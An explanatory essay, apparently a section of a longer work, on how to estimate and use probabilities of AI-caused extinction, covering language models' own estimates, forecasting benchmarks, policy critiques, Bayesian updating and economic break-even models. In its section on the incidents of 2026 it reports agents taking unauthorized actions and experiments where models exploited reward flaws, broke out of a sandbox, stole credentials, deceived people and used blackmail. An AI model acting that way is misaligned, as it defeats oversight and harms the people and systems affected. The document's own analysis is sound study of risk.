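In November 2026, Kauk put the AI Impacts question about human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment to 241 language models from 33 developers, five times each, without web access. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. AI researchers' answers to the same question in 2023 varied five times as much.

Kauk warns that the close agreement among the 241 respondents is probably not strong evidence, because the models' answers are likely to echo their training data, which includes published polls of experts. In 18% of their explanations, the models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. The question's wording came from a well-known survey, so some models may have seen both the question and the survey's results. If so, the models' 10% estimate mostly repeats what people had already written, and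 averaging it with the experts' estimates would count the same opinions twice. Kauk adds that the training that shapes how models answer questions may also have shaped their estimates.

Two of Kauk's findings are harder to explain if the models are only repeating published estimates. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates. A typical model at the cheap end gave 7%, compared with 13.2% at the expensive end. And when models did more reasoning, their best guess hardly changed, but the upper limit of their uncertainty range rose. More capable models might be assessing the danger better, or they might just be reproducing the literature more accurately. Kauk suggests withholding published estimates from a model's training and checking whether its answer stays the same, which could help to separate these explanations.

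The dashboard's models have a similar problem because they can look up current events. A model that searches the web for the risk of an AI catastrophe will presumably find the estimates of Hinton, Amodei and the Institute's own panel. Even if it weighs them sensibly, its forecast would be closer to an all-things-considered view than to an independent impression.

### What parity with superforecasters means

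The Institute's case for taking the models' forecasts seriously rests largely on ForecastBench, its test of AI forecasting. According to Epoch AI, the test uses questions whose answers nobody knows yet, so a model can't have memorized the answers. Some questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and a program generates others from databases on subjects such as share prices and conflicts.

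The earlier *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, found superforecasters still ahead of AI models. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system came from Cassi AI. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41% of the time. The data therefore fit equal skill well, but the Institute acknowledges that they would also fit a modest difference in either direction.

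The human forecasts in the comparison date from 2024, and the Institute extrapolates from them to score newer questions. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although they are known to do better in teams. Good Judgment has a financial interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the Institute also acknowledges that the extrapolation becomes less reliable with time.

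A second complaint concerns copying. On market questions, forecasters can see the current market price, and an earlier model's answers had followed those prices almost exactly, with a correlation of 0.994. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August 2026, most of them AI systems, and found none that reliably beat the price it was shown. The superforecasters' median didn't either. Copying a good price is a sound way to forecast, but no comparable price exists for human extinction, so a system that relies on one would have only published opinions to copy.

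The systems that reached parity are specialized programs that combine several models and many searches, and they aren't on the dashboard. Alexander estimates that general-purpose models are about six months behind them.

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) found that language models also hedge towards 50%, so they might give 60% to an event with a true probability of 85%. Developers correct this by comparing a model's past forecasts with what happened and then pushing new forecasts towards 0% or 100%. The correction matters a great deal for rare events. A mild one, which squares the odds, turns 60% into 69% but cuts 6% to 0.4%. Nobody knows whether the dashboard's 6% for 2050 needs such a correction, because there are no past catastrophes to compare it with.

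Even if AI systems match superforecasters on ForecastBench, that would not show that their long-term forecasts are reliable. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* points out that most of the resolved questions were short-term, and in the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-term questions did not indicate who was right about the long run. Superforecasters and AI systems also give different estimates of the risk. The median superforecaster in 2022 put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 2.1%, and the dashboard's models put it at 12.3%, nearly six times as high. Four years of news may explain some of the difference, but forecasters with good short-term records can evidently reach very different estimates.

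The dashboard may be more useful for spotting changes than for establishing the level of risk. If the same model, given the same instructions, doubles its estimate after an accident, its reasons are worth reading. The comparison has to be with the same model because the ensemble consists of whichever models lead the capability index, and the headline number could jump just because a more pessimistic model has replaced a less pessimistic one.

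## Whether the numbers rest on evidence

Nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction, so some critics think governments should ignore the estimates. The Princeton researchers Narayanan and Kapoor give the most detailed version of this argument in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), which they republished in October 2026, when p(doom) was in the news. They object to governments imposing costly rules because of these estimates, but not to researchers forecasting extinction or companies using the forecasts privately. They also accept that people can give probabilities to events that happen only once.

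### The case against using the numbers in policy

A government that restricts what people may do owes them an explanation, and Narayanan and Kapoor think a liberal state may not limit freedom because of a contested belief that reasonable people could reject. If a government forbids companies to publish AI models for anyone to download and modify, the companies and users who lose by this can ask where the probability of catastrophe came from. Narayanan and Kapoor see only three ways to answer a sceptic: past frequencies, a theory, or a forecaster's judgement.

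**Past frequencies.** Car insurers can choose between several sets of comparable drivers, and their estimates might differ by 20% depending on the choice, which is accurate enough for selling insurance. Political events are harder to match with past cases, and extinction by AI is harder still. Narayanan and Kapoor say that animal extinctions and the industrial revolution are no evidence about whether people can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it. That is slightly overstated, but the reference classes that Freitas-Groff collected gave estimates from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

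Scientists can use theory to estimate the risk of a global catastrophe that nobody has seen, such as one caused by an asteroid. They have observed thousands of small impacts, and they use the relation between an asteroid's size and how often asteroids of that size hit the Earth to estimate the frequency of much larger impacts. They then use data from nuclear weapons tests and some physics to work out how big an impact would have to be to fill the sky with dust and ruin harvests everywhere. This works because asteroids and dust obey known physical laws. The risk from AI depends on future inventions and on what governments do about them, and there is no comparable theory of either. Some researchers have tried to predict how much computing power human-level AI needs by comparing it with the brain, but even a correct prediction wouldn't show whether people would keep control of that AI.

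In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%, while three quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' reasons and found speculation that anyone might offer. For example, participants suggested that AI might cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold, or look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone.

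They argue that a good record on other questions adds little support to a forecaster's estimate of AI risk. If someone who had correctly predicted many elections announced that aliens would land within a year, few people would start preparing.

They also argue that a track record can't show whether a forecaster exaggerates tiny probabilities. Suppose forecaster F always states the true probability, and forecaster G does too, except that she never goes below 1%. G gives 1% to a one-in-a-million event, which is ten thousand times too high. But if they answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100%, G's minimum affects only about one of her forecasts in a hundred, and chance differences in their scores on the other questions obscure the effect. If G's lowest forecast is ε, the number of questions needed to be confident that F will outscore her is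 roughly 1/ε⁶ under the Brier score, or a trillion when ε = 0.01.

The problem is less hopeless than the figure of a trillion makes it seem, because an organizer could look only at questions about unlikely events, and a few hundred of those would be enough to cast serious doubt on G. But few forecasters have answered that many, and a forecaster who passed the test could still be wrong about AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published estimates are too high. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI will change the world, and many forecasters belong to circles that worry about existential risk. They add that under some scoring rules the penalty for giving 0% to something that happens is unlimited, so an unsure forecaster will lean towards the top of her range. This last reason is weak. A forecaster who finds risks of 0.1% and 10% equally plausible gets her best expected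 score by reporting the mean, 5.05%. That is well above 0.1%, but it is also the right number for a decision, because she has to allow for both possibilities.

They conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and adopt policies that do some good even if the existential risk is negligible.

### What the critics of autumn 2026 add

In a Financial Times column of September 2026, Tim Harford points out that even an accurate forecast may be no use. A mainframe maker once carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. The forecast may have been perfectly accurate, but the company's planners hadn't seriously considered whether the computing would happen on mainframes or on laptops and game consoles. Similarly, a government that knew p(doom) was 10% still wouldn't know whether to worry more about escaped AI agents or about terrorists with AI-designed viruses.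 It would need a separate estimate for each danger, so Harford's point isn't an argument against making estimates.

In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) argues that when the public trusts a famous expert's p(doom), it is trusting a reputation, because there is no method to trust. She says averaging many experts' estimates doesn't help, since it turns many baseless numbers into one. That is true if none of the experts knows anything relevant, but if each knows a little and they don't all make the same mistakes, the average will usually be better than a typical individual's guess. She also thinks talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, such as a scam in which deepfakes of Canada's prime minister helped cheat an 86-year-old woman out of nearly $1 million. She may be right, but that has no bearing on whether 10% is a good estimate.

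Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* discusses a complaint by Marcus, an AI sceptic, that most of the insiders who predict extinction know very little about the fields relevant to how it would happen. Someone who trains language models may not know how hard it is to make a virus that kills everyone. This criticism is easier to act on than the others, because a forecaster can ask a virologist.

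### Deciding without a number

A government that refuses to estimate the risk still has to decide what to do about it. Suppose a restriction on AI would sacrifice 10 units of value and halve the probability p of a catastrophe that would destroy 1,000. The restriction would prevent an expected loss of p/2 × 1,000, which exceeds 10 if p is above 2%. A government that weighs expected gains against losses and rejects the restriction is acting as if p were below 2%, even if it never states a percentage.

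The philosopher Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that whenever doing nothing is an option, decision-makers must use rough and disputed expert probabilities. He compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger. NASA's managers were aiming for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000 per launch, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. There had been too few launches to calculate the risk from past failures. On the eve of the launch in January 1986, engineers at the company that supplied the booster rockets warned that the cold could make the seals fail. Their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and seven people died. Price admits that the engineers' expertise was much clearer than anyone's expertise about superintelligence, because they had designed the system they were worried about.

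The implied number doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, because a government can refuse a restriction for reasons other than its costs and benefits. A jury that thinks a defendant is 80% likely to be guilty should still acquit him, and its verdict doesn't imply that it thinks he is probably innocent. If coercion needs reasons that the public can assess, a government might likewise reject a restriction that it privately expects to be worthwhile.

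Scott Alexander defends stating probabilities as numbers in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. He notes that it is "very unlikely" that people will reach Pluto by 2050, and also "very unlikely" that they will reach the Andromeda galaxy. The second is far less likely, and numbers would show the difference. A number also needn't imply much knowledge. The chance of heads is 50% for a fair coin, and also for one you know is biased if you don't know which way.

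Alexander's best evidence that probabilities of single events mean something is Samotsvety, a forecasting team whose numbers are well calibrated. If they give a president a 17% chance of being impeached, an oil trader will do better in the long run by using their number than by guessing. But the trader trusts the number because of the team's record, and no such record exists for predictions of human extinction. Alexander accepts that people should hold probabilities about AI more lightly than probabilities about politics, but he still thinks a percentage is the clearest way to state a lightly held opinion.

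He goes too far when he says that someone with no knowledge should put the chance that AI can destroy the world at 50%. By the same reasoning, someone equally ignorant who distinguished three outcomes, such as extinction, disempowerment and survival in freedom, could give each a one-third chance, which makes the chance of catastrophe two thirds.

An example from Narayanan and Kapoor supports their opponents' view that numbers are clearer than words. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor take this as a sign that people read the same numbers very differently, and remark that 15% is about a thousand times what they would call techno-optimistic, which puts their limit near 0.015%. If Khan had only said that she was optimistic, nobody would have noticed how far her view was from theirs.

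### Who has to prove what

Narayanan and Kapoor say that the superforecasters' figures may be vast overestimates and that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, though they don't claim that the risk is negligible. A reader commenting below their essay asks how they can be confident about the effect of restrictions if forecasts are so unreliable. The question is fair, because saying that a policy raises the risk means comparing two probabilities of catastrophe. They promised to argue for their claim about restrictions in a later essay.

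Confident claims that the risk is negligible do no better on their three tests. People who make them have no past cases of superhuman AI to count and no theory of what it would do, which again leaves only judgement. Some are confident because they expect AI to stop improving before it becomes dangerous. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, agrees that progress will level off eventually, but sees no compelling reason to expect this at any particular point, such as just below human ability. Pinker, a psychologist, had said in 2023 that he doubted AI would improve exponentially. Alexander's argument removes a reason for confidence but doesn't show that there is a danger, since AI could go far beyond human ability and still be safe.

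If neither side can prove its case, a government still has to decide what to do. Narayanan and Kapoor think that people who want to restrict others' freedom have to justify their estimates, and they leave aside the reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk. Price puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to dismiss the danger, because ignoring a real catastrophe does so much more harm than investigating an imaginary one. People should therefore take worse outcomes seriously at lower probabilities.

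One objection to Price's rule is that it would let anyone demand anything by describing a terrible enough catastrophe, however far-fetched. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. Price answers that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny. But Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody should trust those probabilities, so his answer will satisfy only people who already trust the experts to some degree.

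The two burdens can fit together, since some measures restrict freedom much more than others. Research into the danger forces hardly anyone to do anything, and Price's low bar seems right for it. Gowers joined the advisory panel of the new Mathematical AI Safety Institute although he is not an expert and doesn't know how worried he ought to be. He thinks that with so much at stake, many people should be thinking about the problem. Narayanan and Kapoor could agree with all of this. A ban on publishing models needs a stronger case, because it takes something away from people who may not believe in the danger. (People who do believe in it can reply that the companies are imposing something on them.)

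Gowers also suggests a way to test a confident dismissal of the risk. He describes the debate as layers, starting with the objections that come to mind first, then the standard replies, then the replies to those, and so on. Until recently, he says, his own objections came from the first layer. Someone who thinks the risk is negligible should at least know the standard replies and have answers to them.

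### Where people who disagree still agree

Estimates that differ a great deal can support the same decision. In the example above, the restriction is worthwhile at any risk over 2%, so the decision is the same whether the risk is 3% or 30%. A commenter on Hanania's article similarly says that a risk of either 2% or 17% would be a reason to try to lower the chance of extinction by a few orders of magnitude.

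How far AI experts and superforecasters agree depends on the level of risk that matters for the decision. About three quarters of the AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave extinction by 2100 a probability of at least 0.25%, and so did more than half of the superforecasters. So a measure that is worthwhile at 0.25% has majority support in both groups, if they agree about its costs and effects. A measure that needs a risk of 2% still has majority support among the AI experts, but at least three quarters of the superforecasters put the risk below that. The lowest quarter of the superforecasters gave estimates so small that Narayanan and Kapoor couldn't distinguish them from zero on the graph.

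Agreement is also weaker evidence if the people who agree share a bias. The superforecasters' agreement should probably count for more here than that of AI safety researchers, who might have chosen another job if they had thought the risk negligible.

### What the incidents of 2026 are evidence for

In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably say that little evidence would change anyone's mind about extinction from AI. Since then, AI agents have taken serious actions that nobody authorized. The Los Angeles Times describes the July attack by about 700 OpenAI agents as partly what people who fear AI had long worried about. Financial Express lists several experiments in which models behaved similarly. In one, a model trained in an environment where it could exploit flaws in its reward system broke out of a simulated sandbox (an isolated test environment), stole credentials and attacked infrastructure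 to complete its task. In others, models deceived people or used blackmail. These controlled tests can't show that a model would escape into the real world, but the July attack reached a real company.

The incidents are strong evidence that agents will sometimes use forbidden means to reach a goal that people gave them, and that a leading company can fail to keep them isolated. They are much weaker evidence that agents seek power for its own sake, since the agents in July were mostly trying to find out how a test was scored. They provide almost no evidence about whether AI could overpower humanity. Even Hubinger considers the risk from present models low.

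How far a person's estimate should move depends on what they expected. The rule is

new odds = old odds × P(incident if AI will cause a catastrophe) / P(incident if it won't)

Suppose someone had given such an incident an 80% chance if AI was on course for catastrophe and a 40% chance if it wasn't, because careless companies will have accidents either way. The incident should double her odds of catastrophe, raising a 10% estimate to about 18% or a 0.1% estimate to 0.2%. If she had expected agents to misbehave in almost any case, and had put the chances at 95% and 80%, her 10% estimate should rise only to about 12%. Someone who had thought such an attack practically impossible, with chances of 50% and 5%, should multiply his odds by ten. People who predicted the incidents therefore have less reason to raise their estimates now than people who dismissed the idea.

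Applying the same factor to every incident would be a mistake. Doubling the odds for each of ten incidents would raise a probability of 0.1% to 51%, but the incidents involve similar models trained in similar ways, so anyone who has heard about one should find the next less surprising. Accidents will also increase as more agents are used, even if no agent is more dangerous than before. And an attack that frightens companies into improving their safeguards may leave the world safer.

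If the incidents raise Carlsmith's probability that safe systems are much harder to build from 40% to 60%, and nothing else in his chain of steps changes, his total rises from 5.1% to 7.7%. I expect that most people who had followed the field would see their own estimates rise by roughly the same proportion, or at most double, though the probabilities in this calculation are themselves judgements.

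### Giving a range

A forecaster who can't choose between 0.1% and 20% can give the whole range, which philosophers call an imprecise probability. Ranges distinguish Alexander's two coins, because the chance of heads is exactly 50% for the fair coin and could be almost anything for the other.

A decision-maker can use a range by comparing the options at each value in it. An example is the choice of whether to adopt the restriction that gives up 10 units and halves the chance of losing 1,000.

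| Range for the risk | Is the restriction worth its cost? |
|---|---|
| 0.1% to 1% | no, at every value |
| 3% to 20% | yes, at every value |
| 0.1% to 20% | only above 2% |

With the widest range, 0.1% to 20%, the government needs a further rule to decide. If it is cautious, it will compare the options at their worst. At a risk of 20%, the expected loss is 200 units without the restriction and 110 with it, so the government should restrict. If it compares the options at their best, at a risk of 0.1%, the expected losses are 1 unit and 10.5 units, so it shouldn't. Giving a range is more honest than giving a single number, but here it makes the decision depend on the government's attitude to risk.

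Sometimes an option is good at every risk estimate in the range. A measure that halves the risk for 0.2 units is worth taking at any risk above 0.04%, which covers the whole range. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend something similar, but they want policies that help even if the risk is negligible. At zero risk, a measure has to bring some other benefit, as better computer security would. The reader who questioned their confidence also asked whether the policies shouldn't help if the risk is high, and a government that takes its uncertainty seriously should ask for policies that help in both cases.

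Choosing the range is still a matter of judgement. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) describes a method that starts from single pieces of evidence. Someone might decide that what we know about human adaptability gives a 30% probability that humanity survives the next thousand years and a 10% probability that it doesn't. The other 60% stays unassigned because this evidence doesn't favour either outcome. On this evidence alone, the risk of extinction could be anywhere from 10% to 70%, and further evidence can narrow that range.

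### Allowing for a flawed argument

A more specific doubt is that the argument behind an estimate contains a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a scientist who calculates the probability of a catastrophe is really giving its probability if the calculation is right. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

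where the upright bar means "if". Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so we give it only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed we still think the catastrophe very unlikely, say one in a thousand. The total is

0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

or about one in a million, a thousand times what the report said. Almost all of it comes from the chance of a mistake. If the report had said one in a trillion, the total would still be about one in a million. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 10^−40. At that level the number tells us almost nothing, because a slip in the reasoning is so much more likely.

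A one in a thousand chance of a flaw is, if anything, too low. Researchers who studied retractions in a large medical database estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers got as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Many serious mistakes never lead to a retraction. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1–2% of the time, even though they know a patient's life may depend on it.

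Ord and colleagues suggest looking for mistakes at three levels: the theory, the model that applies it to the case, and the calculation. If we are 99.9% sure of the theory, 99% sure of the model given the theory, and 99.9% sure of the arithmetic, the chance that everything is right is 0.999 × 0.99 × 0.999, or 98.8%, which leaves a 1.2% chance of a flaw. A second, independent argument for the same conclusion helps a great deal, because both arguments would have to be wrong for the conclusion to lose its support.

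The formula affects high, low and middling estimates of AI risk very differently. The chances of a flaw in this table are only illustrations.

| Risk if the argument is sound | Chance that it is flawed | Risk if it is flawed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10% | 5% | 0.51% |
| 10% | 10% | 5% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 50% | 1% | 5.5% |
| 99.99% | 10% | 5% | 90.5% |

Modest doubt about the underlying arguments raises the lowest estimate fiftyfold and lowers near-certainty of doom to about 90%, but it hardly changes an estimate of 10%. Even someone who thinks the argument for 10% is as likely to be wrong as right is left with more than 5%. To get from 10% to 0.1%, they would have to be at least 99% sure that the argument is flawed. Calling the case for AI risk speculative is therefore not enough to show that the risk is negligible.

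Narayanan and Kapoor object that we can't use a model to estimate its own chance of being wrong, or the risk if it is wrong, so the new terms are guesses too. Ord and colleagues also doubt that anyone can estimate these terms accurately, but think crude values are enough to change how people read a very low estimate. The formula is most useful for such estimates. For example, someone who puts the overall risk at one in a million, and admits a 1% chance that her argument is flawed, has to believe that the risk would be at most 1 in 10,000 even if it were flawed, which she may find hard to defend.

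### What a review of the methods found

Beard and colleagues collected 67 published claims about the probability of existential hazards, including asteroids, pandemics and AI. They informally rated each method behind the claims for its use of evidence (rigour), its handling of uncertainty, how easily a small research group could apply it, and its usefulness for policy and communication.

| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Ease of use | Usefulness |
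|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purely statistical arguments about humanity's place in history | very low | very low | high | very low |
| Simple models and extrapolation from past data | low | low | high | low |
| Fault trees, which map the ways a system can fail | medium | low | medium | medium |
| Bayesian networks, which also track how the causes affect each other | medium to high | high | low | medium |
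| Adapting detailed scientific models, if done well | high | high | very low | high |
| One person's judgement | low to medium | very low | high | low |
| Averaging experts' judgements | medium | low | medium | low |

About 45% of the sources, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on opinion without direct reference to data, a model or an analytical argument. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's description of the AI estimates, although people have since split the risk into steps and collected past cases far more carefully.

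However, people who have data and a model can still disagree. Two groups used the same simple model to estimate the risk that research on influenza viruses would cause a pandemic, and their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million, even though there are records of past laboratory accidents. So AI is not the only danger about which governments have to make decisions using very unreliable numbers.

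Beard and colleagues found no single best method. They recommend wider use of structured expert panels such as the Delphi technique, which the MIT researchers later applied to AI. They also describe a way of averaging that gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. This method has outperformed simple averaging in several studies, but nobody can test an expert on past existential catastrophes.

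Their main complaint is that people who study existential risk often go on citing poorly made estimates when better ones exist. Most people can learn to state their own uncertainty reliably in a few hours, using free training tools, but few of those who published personal estimates said they had done so.

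## Weighing the outcomes as a gamble

A government that puts the risk of extinction from advanced AI at 10% may still have a reason to build it, because controllable AI could make people far richer and cure most diseases. Some economists and philosophers therefore treat the choice as a gamble in which everyone dies with probability p and life otherwise becomes much better. Declining leaves life roughly as it is, and waiting preserves the chance to gamble later at better odds.

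### The break-even probability

To compare the options, we need a value for each outcome. Let u(now) be the value of life as it is and u(gain) its value if AI goes well, and count extinction as zero. The gamble's expected utility is then (1 − p) × u(gain). This equals u(now) at the break-even probability

p* = 1 − u(now)/u(gain)

The gamble is better than declining if p is below p*, and worse if p is above it. Someone who thinks success would make life twice as valuable should accept a risk of up to 50%, but only up to 9% if they think it would make life a tenth more valuable.

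A catastrophe that leaves survivors needs its own value, u(bad), and the formula becomes

p* = (u(gain) − u(now)) / (u(gain) − u(bad))

Suppose life is worth 6 now and 6.9 after a success. The break-even probability is 13% if the bad outcome is extinction, worth 0. It rises to 23% if the bad outcome is a disempowered life worth 3, and falls to 7% if it is a life so miserable that it is worth −6. A single p(doom) that combines extinction with disempowerment can't be put into the formula until someone decides how bad each would be.

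The formula only compares outcomes. Whether anyone may take even a favourable gamble with other people's lives without their consent is a separate question.

### What greater wealth is worth

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) starts from the value that Americans place on staying alive. A typical figure for a year of life in the United States is $250,000, about six times the roughly $40,000 that the average person consumes in a year.

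He then has to assume how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Economists measure this with a number called relative risk aversion. If it is 1, utility is logarithmic, so it rises by the same amount with every doubling of consumption. If it is 2, each doubling adds half as much utility as the one before.

The effect of this assumption is easiest to see in a one-shot simplification of Jones's model, in which people choose once and consumption stays constant afterwards. Let c be consumption as a multiple of today's, and let present life be worth 6 units. The two utility functions are

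u(c) = 6 + ln c (logarithmic)

u(c) = 7 − 1/c (risk aversion of 2)

If AI multiplies consumption by ten, life is worth 8.3 units on the first function and 6.9 on the second. The break-even probabilities are 1 − 6/8.3, or 28%, and 1 − 6/6.9, or 13%.

| Consumption after success | p* with logarithmic utility | p* with risk aversion of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Twice today's | 10% | 8% |
| 10 times | 28% | 13% |
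| 100 times | 43% | 14.2% |
| No limit | 100% | 14.3% |

With a risk aversion of 2, a life is worth at most 7 units, so no amount of wealth justifies a risk above 1 − 6/7, or about 14%. With logarithmic utility there is no ceiling, and enough wealth would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds that unappealing and notes that much of the economic literature uses risk aversion values above 1.

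In his own first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of extinction in each year that people use it. Using AI for another year is worthwhile as long as 1% of the value of life is less than the 10% gain in consumption. A year of life is initially worth six years' consumption, so people keep using AI until it is worth ten. With logarithmic utility, that takes 40 years, by which time people are 55 times richer and have accepted a one in three chance of extinction. With a risk aversion of 2, life gains value much faster relative to consumption, so they stop after four and a half years, 57% richer, at a total risk of 4%.

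If the yearly risk is 2%, they should never start, because 2% of six years' consumption is 12% of one year's, which is more than the year's growth. Jones says he made up the 1% and the 2%. Since hardly anyone could claim to know which is closer to the truth, a government can't use this model to decide whether to go ahead.

His second model puts the whole risk at the beginning. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, consumption grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite at once. The table shows the highest risk of extinction that would be worth accepting.

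| Relative risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With a risk aversion of 2, even infinite consumption justifies a risk of only 7.1%, half of the 14.3% in the one-shot version. The acceptable risk is lower because people who decline AI still get richer by 2% a year, and with Jones's discounting of the future, that growth alone gives them half of what infinite wealth could add.

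### Longer lives

The last column of the table shows that medicine could matter far more than money. A second house adds less to a person's life than the first did, but a second century of good health might add nearly as much as the first. Jones describes longer lives and extinction as measured in the same units, since both change life expectancy.

In the one-shot version with a risk aversion of 2, suppose success multiplies consumption by ten and doubles the length of life. If all years count equally, the break-even probability rises from 13% to 1 − 6/(2 × 6.9), or 57%. Jones's calculation is more cautious. He halves the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200, but he discounts later years, so the longer life is worth only about a third more. This still raises the acceptable risk from 4.9% to 29%.

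Someone who puts p at 10% and has a risk aversion of 2 should therefore decline an AI that brings only 10% growth, but accept one that also lets people live to 200. Anyone defending the gamble at that level of risk has to argue that AI would greatly lengthen lives, not just create abundance, and that safer systems couldn't provide the same medicine.

### Paying for better odds

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that somebody will build advanced AI anyway and asks how much it is worth paying to make it safer. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual GDP per capita.

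How much of that a country should spend depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. In Jones's main case, there is a 1% risk of extinction, which strikes once, after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. For comparison, the United States lost nearly 4% of GDP by limiting economic activity during the Covid-19 pandemic, a threat with a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

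Nobody knows how much spending would reduce the risk, so Jones ran ten million simulations with different assumptions. The best share of GDP to spend on safety averaged 8.1%, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, because the risk was tiny or spending hardly reduced it. In the main case, assuming an initial risk of 0.1% instead of 1% would make it best to spend nothing. Someone who agrees with the most sceptical forecasters about the risk can therefore accept Jones's method and still reject the spending.

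All of these results are based only on the interests of people alive today. If a future population of the same size also counts, and each life in it is worth twice the remaining life of an average American today, the best share in the main case rises to 29.5%.

### When gains and dangers arrive together

The gamble so far has had two outcomes. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, which they revised in April 2026, divide it into four steps. AI that can do all economically valuable work arrives with probability p₁. It takes over the important decisions with probability p₂. Its goals conflict with human wellbeing from the start with probability p₃. If they don't, it may still be unable to correct them when circumstances change, with probability p₄. These are conditional probabilities, like Carlsmith's, so

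p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

The second term covers extinctions that come late. For example, an AI might serve people well for decades and then refuse to change course when its factories turn out to be poisoning them.

Growiec and Prettner think economic growth could explode only after AI has taken over, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold it back. If so, the largest gains and the danger of extinction come from the same event. Two people with similar values of p(doom) may then be considering very different gambles, as two of Growiec and Prettner's illustrative scenarios show.

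| p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | p(doom) | Chance of explosive growth that benefits people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 20% | 10.5% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 15% | 65% |

In the first scenario, humans most likely stay in charge and get moderately faster growth. If a takeover happens, it is about twice as likely to end in disaster as in explosive growth that benefits people. In the second, a takeover is likely and usually goes well.

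Growiec and Prettner conclude that a planner acting for humanity would pay a great deal to reduce the risk, and might prefer not to develop such AI if the risk can't be eliminated. As in Jones's models, the planner would accept a high risk for the sake of growth only if its utility function had no ceiling. Growiec and Prettner note that most estimates of individual risk aversion imply a ceiling, but warn that nobody knows whether estimates based on people's financial choices apply to the survival of the species.

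When extinction comes late, the results also depend heavily on discounting. Suppose AI makes everyone ten times richer for a century and then certainly kills them all. With a risk aversion of 2 and a discount rate of 2% a year, this outcome is worth 5.97 units, almost the same as the 6 units for life continuing forever as it is. Anyone who finds that absurd has reason to be wary of break-even figures from models that discount the future at this rate.

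### Russian roulette or surgery

The computer scientist Stuart Russell and others have compared developing superintelligence to Russian roulette. A player with one bullet in a six-chamber revolver has a 17% chance of dying, and would be safe if he put the gun down. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) thinks this comparison is misleading because nobody alive today is safe. About 170,000 people die every day, and without a great advance in medicine everyone else will die too. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who may die during surgery but will certainly die before long without it.

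Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which here means that he counts only what happens to people who already exist. He puts their average remaining life at 40 years. If superintelligence ended ageing and kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, they could expect to live another 1/0.0007 years, or roughly 1,400. With years of life in place of utility, the break-even formula gives

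p* = 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

So launching superintelligence immediately rather than never would raise the life expectancy of people alive today, even if it had a 96% chance of killing them all.

That result depends mostly on the 1,400 years. If AI gave people only 20 extra years, the break-even probability would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. The result also depends on how Bostrom's simplest model values future years, because it counts a person's thousandth year as highly as their next one. He admits that few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, although the toss wouldn't change their life expectancy. If people discount future years at 3% a year, which he calls a medium rate, the break-even probability falls from 97% to about 44%, which is still far above most estimates of the risk.

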